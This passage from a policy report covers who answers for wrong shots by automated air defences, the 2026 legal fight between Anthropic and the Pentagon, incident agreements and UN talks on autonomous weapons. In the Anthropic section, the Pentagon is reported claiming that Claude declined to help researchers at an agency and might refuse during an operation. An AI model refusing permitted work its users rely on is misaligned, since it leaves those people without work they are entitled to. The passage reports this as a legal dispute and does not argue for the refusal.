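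The Cove treats command responsibility as the legal basis for accountability when an AI model recommends a strike. The doctrine fits an automatic shot less well, because a launcher is not a subordinate and can't commit a crime, so there may be no crime for the commander to have prevented. Prosecutors would do better to look at what the commander did personally.

Suppose test reports showed that lowering the threshold to 90 per cent raised the chance of a wrong shot at a passing airliner from one in a million to one in 20,000. With 500 flights a day, the launcher would fire at an airliner about once every 40 days on average. If the officer from C had read those reports and left the airspace open, that decision would look reckless. The Yugoslavia tribunal accepted recklessness for the crime of attacking civilians, but the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge.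 National charges such as manslaughter or dereliction of duty may therefore be more realistic. If nobody had shown the officer the reports, investigators would have to find out whether someone held them back or the officer never asked for them.

With newer software, a commander could know much less about how a response was decided. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, considers agents built on large language models that combine battlefield data. Such an agent might match a radar reading of 45 miles an hour and a camera reading of 38 to the same vehicle, direct another sensor to check, and change its priorities as the situation changes. Davidovic argues that human judgment then has little effect on that part of the process, even if a person later approves the weapon's use. She concludes that armed forces can't justify using these agents to combine data or manage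 a battle when lives are at stake. A commander who claimed not to know about the agent's choices would still have to explain why they had allowed it to make them.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

Critics of autonomous weapons argue that these weapons can kill unlawfully and leave nobody culpable. The programmers did not foresee the particular error, the commander did not choose the target, and it makes no sense to punish a machine. Those who authorised the weapon would then have a way to kill people without anyone facing the consequences.

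One reply is that human soldiers also kill civilians by mistake, and courts seldom convict them if the mistake was honest. Heller (2023) compares human and machine mistakes and rejects the idea that people at war perceive accurately and reason well. If a tired crew and a faulty classifier would each have shot down the airliner without criminal intent, the lack of a conviction is not unique to automated responses.

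This comparison is more persuasive about a single shot than about a system. A crew's mistake usually ends with that crew, while a faulty classifier can repeat its mistake at every battery that uses it. More people also had time to prevent the classifier's mistake. Engineers chose the training data, testers saw the error rates, officials approved the weapon, and a commander set the threshold and decided where to use it. They remain answerable for those decisions even if nobody can answer for the moment of firing. Criminal law still leaves a gap, because carelessness spread over twenty people may not amount to a crime by any of them. Governments can narrow that gap by naming in advance who approves the tests, the threshold and the area of use.

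Erskine and Miller warn that the same gap could arise if leaders who think of AI systems as increasingly human imagine that the systems can bear responsibility, and so excuse themselves. A state that relies on opaque software may also be unable to explain why it used force, which would make it harder for its citizens and other governments to hold it to account.

### The operator closest to the weapon

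If nobody higher up accepts the blame, it may fall on the operator. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. B's operator could stop the launcher with a button, so investigators might conclude that the operator failed to supervise it. But the screen showed a cruise missile at 93 per cent confidence, and the operator had perhaps 18 seconds to disagree.

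A unit commander can receive the heaviest sentence even when investigators also blame higher authorities, as happened after a shootdown in which a person decided to fire. In January 2020 an Iranian missile crew near Tehran mistook Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 for a hostile missile and shot it down, killing all 176 people aboard. An Iranian court gave by far the heaviest sentence to the commander of the missile unit. Canadian government investigators also blamed higher authorities, who had left the airspace open to airliners while their air defences were on alert for an American attack.

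A fair inquiry would judge operators by what they could see and how much time they had. After a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado in 2003, the inquiry did much of this by examining the crew's training and the computer's criteria as well as the decision to launch.

### The supplier as a party

The state remains the responsible party even if a company sold it a faulty classifier, but families could try to sue the company. American law makes that difficult. Relatives of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the United States and several companies that helped build the Aegis system. A federal appeals court dismissed both sets of claims in 1992 because American law bars suits over the military's wartime combat activities and the court extended that protection to the manufacturers.

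Outside combat, the Supreme Court held in 1988 that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of dangers it knew about and the government did not. The duty to warn would matter greatly for AI. If A's supplier knew that its model confused climbing airliners with missiles in certain weather and did not disclose this, it might lose this protection. How "precise specifications" would apply to a trained model is also unclear, because nobody specifies each of its settings.

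A supplier may also keep changing a model after the sale. The Cove reports that scholars disagree about whether armed forces must repeat their legal review of a decision-support system when someone updates, retrains or replaces its model. It calls for the Australian military to publish a rule on when to repeat the review. This would help establish responsibility, since an investigator could see whether the supplier had reported the change and who had accepted it.

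### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Suppliers may also try to limit how armed forces use their models. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. After talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, which can keep its products out of military contracts. He issued the formal determination on 3 March, four days after announcing it, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

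The Pentagon argued in court that it could not depend on Claude. It cited an agency where the model had declined to help researchers, and a possible operation that Anthropic had said would breach its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Anthropic argued that the government was retaliating against it for speaking publicly about the risks of AI, and that officials had not followed the required procedure. Its spokesperson said the company remained "focused on working productively with the government", as quoted in Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

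The Pentagon had issued designations under two statutes, and the courts reached different results on them. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled for Anthropic under a law about the risk that an "adversary" might compromise a system. She found that the designation was unlawful and violated the company's constitutional rights, and she permanently blocked it. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That statute covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a system, and Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority did not require hostile intent. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of its public statements.

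Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny (2026), in *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request still appeared to be pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. Until the full court decides otherwise, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic's products out of its contracts under the second statute.

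Lawyers disagree about how far the appeals court's reasoning extends. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that the government could use the reasoning against other contractors it dislikes. Steptoe describes a narrower inquiry, in which the judges asked only whether the Pentagon's determination was reasonable and resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was involved.

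The rulings affect how governments and suppliers might divide responsibility for a wrong shot, although they concern procurement and do not decide who would answer for one. A commander needs to know before a missile appears whether the software will work, so any limit a supplier imposes has to be clear when the armed forces buy the software. But if a supplier can't refuse a use it considers unsafe, the government has a weaker case for making the supplier share liability. A written objection from the supplier could also become evidence that the government knew about the danger.

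### What investigators would need

In the case of the airliner, no single state would hold enough evidence to explain the shot.

| What investigators must find out | Evidence | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| What the radar detected | Raw radar data, to compare with the airliner's transponder and civilian radar | A, and air traffic control |
| Why the software saw a missile | The exact version of the model, its training data and its test results | A and its supplier |
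| Why the launcher fired | Its mode, the rules in force and the time of each step | B |
| Why the threshold was 90 per cent | The order, and the error rates the commander had seen | The alliance, and perhaps C |
| Whether anyone could have stopped it | The operator's display and voice recordings | B |

Investigators can run experiments on a trained model even if nobody can read an explanation from its settings. They could feed the recorded radar data into an exact copy of the model, then change the airliner's height, speed or transponder signal one at a time to see which change removes the missile label. This works only if A has kept that version of the model. The agents that Davidovic describes would be harder to test because they also retain information from earlier tasks, so A would need to have saved the agent's memory as it was at the time.

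As with the logs of a shared system, allies may withhold this evidence to protect their sensors and rules, and the supplier may treat its training data as a trade secret. Allies also often share classified material on condition that the recipient doesn't pass it on without permission, so B might have a record showing that A's label was wrong but be unable to give it to D's investigators.

One country's control over evidence has obstructed a close ally's inquiry before. In March 2003 two American A-10 pilots attacked a British convoy in Iraq and killed Lance Corporal of Horse Matty Hull. His family learned only years later that there was a cockpit recording. The United States would not let the British coroner play it in open court until a newspaper published it in February 2007. The coroner then found the killing unlawful. The recording was important evidence of what the pilots had seen and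 doubted. An automated launcher would have no such conversation to record, so its data would matter even more.

Secrecy can also leave a public dispute unresolved. In 2024 journalists at +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that Israeli personnel had approved some targets from an AI system called Lavender in about 20 seconds each. The Israeli military replied that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence and called the reported figures baseless. As The Cove points out, the procedure was either inadequate or too poorly documented to withstand an independent review.

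Courts have some ways to deal with missing records. Erskine and Miller describe a proposal by the scholar Sarah Logan to borrow rules of evidence from international criminal law, so that investigators could apportion accountability without internal documents or complete certainty. The International Court of Justice took a similar approach in 1949, after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. Because Britain could not investigate freely there, the court let it rely more heavily on circumstantial evidence. But when Britain withheld its own naval orders as secret, the court did not treat the refusal as evidence against Britain. D could therefore use the wreckage, civilian radar and the timing of the shot to build a case against B, which operated the launcher. D would have much more trouble proving what A's engineers or the officer from C had known.

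## What could rival states agree to keep automated responses from colliding?

Rival states could most easily agree on how their ships, aircraft and drones behave near one another, because each side can watch the other's behaviour but can't inspect its software. The United States and the Soviet Union made such an agreement for their navies in 1972. No states have yet made one for autonomous systems. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, but they have published very little about how it would work. In November, states at UN talks on autonomous weapons agreed to continue their work for two more years but didn't decide whether new rules would be binding.

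### The flash crash and the missing referee

Financial markets have already had to deal with automated systems that trigger each other. On 6 May 2010 American share prices plunged within minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down about 9 per cent on the day.

According to the two American market regulators, the trigger was an investment fund's program that began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its pace by recent trading volume, regardless of price. Fast trading programs bought the contracts and sold them on to each other, which raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. In one 14-second stretch, the fast traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more. The futures exchange's computer then stopped trading in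 the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise.

Regulators later extended such halts. American exchanges now reject trades priced too far from a share's recent average, and pause trading in that share for five minutes if its price stays at the limit for 15 seconds. A 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500 normally stops the whole market for 15 minutes, as happened four times in March 2020.

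The defence analyst Paul Scharre compared automated warfare to the 2010 flash crash in his 2018 book *Army of None*. The comparison helps explain how automated responses could collide, because each trading program followed its own rules and the damage came from the way they interacted. But the remedies used in markets are a poor guide for war. Regulators can halt all traders at once, so nobody loses by stopping first, and after the crash the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. Rival armed forces have no authority above them that can order a halt, so a state that stops firing alone may be hit while it waits, and any deaths are irreversible.

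A halt that people expect can also make them rush to act before it. China introduced a market-wide trading halt in January 2016 and dropped it within a week, after investors had apparently rushed to sell before trading stopped. Two navies that agreed to stop automatic fire after a certain number of shots might have a similar reason to fire early.

States could still build halts into their own systems. Suppose a ship's system may fire automatically at a rival's drones twice and then needs an officer's permission. If the rival has the same limit, the two systems can exchange at most four shots before people have to decide. The limit shouldn't apply to incoming missiles, since a ship that stops intercepting them may sink, and destroying a missile doesn't kill anyone on the other side. The number should probably stay secret, because a rival that knew it could send three drones, and the ship would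 need permission to fire at the third.

### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s, American and Soviet forces had several accidents at sea, any of which could have looked like an attack. Their warships followed each other closely, cut across each other's paths and sometimes collided. The American destroyer Walker scraped against two Soviet warships on consecutive days in May 1967. A year later, a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after flying low past an American aircraft carrier.

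The two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972. It did not limit how many ships either side had or where they could sail. Its main rules concerned conduct:

- ships must follow the international rules for avoiding collisions, and those watching another ship must keep far enough away not to endanger it;
- crews must not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at passing ships;
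- ships must use agreed signals to show what they are doing when they manoeuvre near each other;
- each side must normally give three to five days' notice of actions on the high seas that could endanger ships or aircraft.

The navies exchanged information about incidents through their attachés and met every year to review them. Officers could settle complaints among themselves before they became diplomatic disputes. Serious incidents became less frequent, although the agreement could not prevent deliberate ones. In 1988, two Soviet ships bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union claimed.

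The agreement was easy to check because the crew of each ship could see and photograph the other. Soviet negotiators wanted it to set fixed minimum distances, but the Americans resisted, and the final text leaves the safe distance to the commander's judgment. An autonomous boat needs a specified distance or a formula for calculating one.

In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement", citing the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement as a precedent. It would aim to prevent accidental escalation and reduce doubt about whether anyone intended a machine's behaviour. Such doubt was serious in RAND's wargame, where American players could not make sense of a blockade directed by an AI. Horowitz and Scharre also suggested marking autonomous systems and keeping them out of certain areas.

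### What an agreement could contain

Arms control has usually relied on things that inspectors can measure. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles measured neutrons from warheads to distinguish two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside. AI has no equivalent test that experts on both sides would accept. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that the time may not yet be right for AI arms control, and point to confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without limiting weapons.

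The table applies two tests to the measures that an incidents agreement might include.

| Measure | Could a rival check it? | Could it reveal too much? |
|---|---|---|
| Signals before a manoeuvre or a warning shot | Yes, by recording them | Little, if the signals are standard |
| Minimum distances | Yes, by radar or satellite navigation records | Possibly the range at which a system fires |
| Marks on uncrewed or autonomous craft | The mark, but not the software's current mode | Which craft a rival can harass without killing anyone |
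| Areas where automatic fire is barred | Only partly, and mostly after a shot | Where a state keeps its defences under tighter control |
| Notice of malfunctions | Partly, from its own tracking data | A weakness that the rival could exploit |

**Signals and distances** are the best place to start. The agreed distance should depend on speed. If an officer needs 60 seconds to assess an approaching craft, a boat moving at 20 metres a second should stay 1.2 kilometres away, and a drone flying at 250 metres a second should stay 15 kilometres away. Both sides could use the same formula without disclosing when their weapons would fire. Two navies could also agree that their machines should not treat sonar or brief jamming alone as a hostile act, which would avoid the exchange between underwater drones that Deeks imagined.

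**Marking** is less reliable because a crew can switch a weapon from manual to automatic in a second without changing the mark on its side. Marking a system as "uncrewed" may also make rivals more willing to handle it roughly. In March 2023 a Russian fighter struck the propeller of an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea, forcing the drone's operators to bring it down in the water. Russian pilots might have kept further away from a crewed aircraft.

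**A ban on automatic fire** in an area such as the waters around a disputed island would give officers more time where accidents are most likely. But a rival who sees a missile leave a ship can't tell whether a person approved the launch. A rule that keeps certain weapons out of the area altogether would be easier to check. If ships may enter, the agreement would have to exempt their close-in guns, because few governments would send a crew into contested waters without a defence against missiles.

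**Notice of malfunctions** has a Cold War precedent. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other immediately about any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. Today, a state could report that its armed drone has lost contact with its operators, give the drone's last position and heading, and accept that the other side may shoot it down. The receiving state could check the position by radar, but not the cause of the malfunction. It would also have to consider whether the notice was cover for an attack, so a notice should never oblige anyone to hold fire.

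Advance notice also has to reach the operators monitoring for attacks. In January 1995 Norway launched a scientific rocket after notifying Russia, but the message did not reach the Russian radar crews. They reported a possible missile attack, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated. An automated system would need the notice as a temporary rule that it could apply to a particular object, area and time.

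### The US–China channel

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September 2026. Both governments announced a dialogue on AI and a communication channel for AI incidents, according to statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House called the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and referred to "SI incidents", because Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "AI". China's State Council used "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents". The dates also differ slightly, with the White House saying the next exchange would take place "by November 2026" and the State Council saying "in November 2026".

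The White House gave no date for opening the channel. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) pointed out that it was also unclear which incidents would justify using it and what each side would have to disclose. In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two countries had established the dialogue and were still setting up the channel, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He expected them to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment in command. His remarks do not establish that the promised exchange had taken place, and neither government appeared to have publicly confirmed it by late November.

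The channel may be of little use for clashes between weapons. Experts who spoke to VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* mostly expected it to handle accidents with civilian AI or attacks that use AI. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought it would likely be used if an AI agent broke into computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the example of an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, said an incident that affected nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

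Triolo pointed out that each government would first need to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. During the attack on Hugging Face in July, the American government could hardly have warned anybody that OpenAI's test was responsible, because the company did not yet know. Both governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they notify each other. If the threshold is too low, officials will constantly receive notices about minor faults, and if it is too high, they may have no practice using the channel when a crisis comes.

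### When the call takes longer than the fight

A hotline can't stop an exchange of fire that lasts seconds. If two systems take turns firing, with one response every ten seconds, and a call takes ten minutes to reach someone who can order a halt, they will have fired 60 times between them. Even a perfect connection would not help much, because the person answering has to find out what happened, believe the explanation and reach the unit concerned.

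A hotline call can still stop people from continuing an exchange that automated systems began. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally launched an unarmed BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan, where it crashed after less than four minutes in Pakistani airspace. Nobody died. The two countries' armies have a hotline, but India did not publicly admit the accident until two days later, and Pakistan complained that it had received no immediate warning. Although a call could not have brought the missile back, India could have used one to tell Pakistani commanders within minutes that no others were coming, which they needed to know to decide whether to respond.

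A crisis line also helps only if someone answers it. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A government may refuse to talk because it is angry, does not yet know the facts, or wants the other side to worry. After an automated incident, it would help if technical officers on both sides could exchange times, positions and a short statement that a launch was unintended, without waiting for ministers to agree on who was to blame.

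Such a channel is most valuable when both systems already limit their own fire. Once the systems reached those limits, officers would have to decide whether to continue, and a call over the channel would give them a reason to stop.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It was the first such joint statement by American and Chinese leaders. It rules out, at least as a matter of policy, a computer that decides to launch by itself.

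The statement is not a treaty, has no means of checking compliance and does not define human control. Even the Soviet Perimeter system might have met its wording, because an officer had to launch the missiles. The statement also leaves out early warning, the choice of targets and the advice that leaders receive, so a state could comply while using a trained model to detect incoming missiles and recommend a response to its president. Stanislav Petrov could doubt the false alarm of 1983 because he knew the warning system was new and saw that it reported only a handful of missiles. A leader with a few minutes to assess a model's conclusion may have no similar reason to doubt it.

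The statement also doesn't cover conventional weapons, including those that could strike a nuclear command centre or an early-warning radar. An automatic attack on such a site might lead people to use nuclear weapons, even though that decision remained fully under human control.

In Washington in September 2026, Xi repeated the general principle that AI should always remain under human control (Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026)). Wider pledges have had less success. A commission advising a series of summits on military AI recommended that states never let AI authorise a nuclear strike. At the third summit, held in Spain, only 35 of 85 countries signed the final declaration, and the United States, China, Russia and Israel did not (Hiebert, *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*).

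### The UN text on autonomous weapons

The main negotiations on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A group of government experts spent three years drafting elements of a possible agreement and adopted them by consensus on 4 September 2026.

The Group of Governmental Experts' *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft, said that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" for the use of such weapons to comply with international law. It did not require a person to approve each shot, but states were to limit the "types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements", keep the weapons under a responsible chain of command, and be able to deactivate them in time. The system was not to change its mission parameters significantly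 without human intervention, including through machine learning during use. These limits largely match the terms of a careful pre-authorisation.

The experts changed the wording before adopting it. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) says the final version still affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment. But references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability were dropped after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes. A commander would need to know about these qualities before authorising a machine to fire.

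One of the most disputed points was whether to include existing defensive weapons. The December draft left open "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems". On the last day of the September session, the chair said that the definition depends on a system's capabilities and that the group had not adopted proposals based on its purpose, according to a machine-generated United Nations transcript. A Phalanx gun would therefore probably count as an autonomous weapon even though it is defensive. The text would not ban it merely for being one, because the prohibitions cover weapons and uses that cannot comply with the law of war.

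The chair, like the Pentagon's directive, distinguished between a particular formation that people have selected and a class of targets from which the machine selects.

Türkiye put on record its interpretation that the text allowed autonomous functions "within mission parameters previously authorized by a human being, including for self-protection", and did not require constant direct human control. If other governments accept that reading, pre-authorised defensive fire would remain lawful under the text. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) would also leave room for such fire, since the committee wants to limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships. Unlike a bus, which may carry soldiers in the morning and schoolchildren in the afternoon, these remain military objects.

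### Treaty or existing law?

The convention's parties met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the text. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement. About 100 states wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Because the convention works by consensus, a single objection was enough to block the proposal. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reported that Russian objections over procedure had already caused several meetings to be cancelled.

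Early on 21 November the parties settled on a compromise that gives the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The Red Cross committee regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations on an instrument in a UN General Assembly committee's October resolution.

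Austria argued for a treaty at a preparatory meeting in September, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. It said that states need legal clarity, that differing national interpretations could undermine the law, and that more discussion without a mandate to negotiate would not settle the remaining disputes. Ukraine, which uses autonomous interceptors against Russian drones, was among the states that supported a protocol or were open to one (LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026)).

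Russia replied that the law of war already applies fully to weapons with AI and that it had heard no convincing argument for further restrictions. It accepted the need for human control but wanted each state to decide what form that control takes. The United States also prefers existing law, and Türkiye said the experts' work should not become the basis for a binding agreement. China welcomed the text and called for a mandate acceptable to everyone, but did not commit to a treaty. Britain stressed the need to keep the consensus and draw on military and technical expertise.

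Existing law binds every state that uses an autonomous weapon, so the dispute is partly about whether its general duties are precise enough. Two governments can agree that a commander must take feasible precautions but disagree about whether this duty allows a launcher to stay in automatic mode for a week. A protocol could set a time limit. The opponents' case for national discretion is weakest here, because a rival can't anticipate a limit it has never seen.

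Even a strong protocol might not prevent two automated systems from triggering each other. The UN text is mainly about protecting civilians and obeying the law of war. Two navies could each keep their drones within a defined area, under a responsible commander and with a working off switch, and still choose areas that overlap. The elements described so far would not require them to tell each other which areas they had chosen.

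States that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as others did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither agreement, and Russia has called it counterproductive to discuss autonomous weapons in another forum. Hiebert wants middle powers to go ahead with a code of conduct that the great powers might adopt later. But a rule for drones that meet in the South China Sea needs the consent of the states whose drones are there. Two navies could agree on signals and distances without waiting for the other 126 parties.
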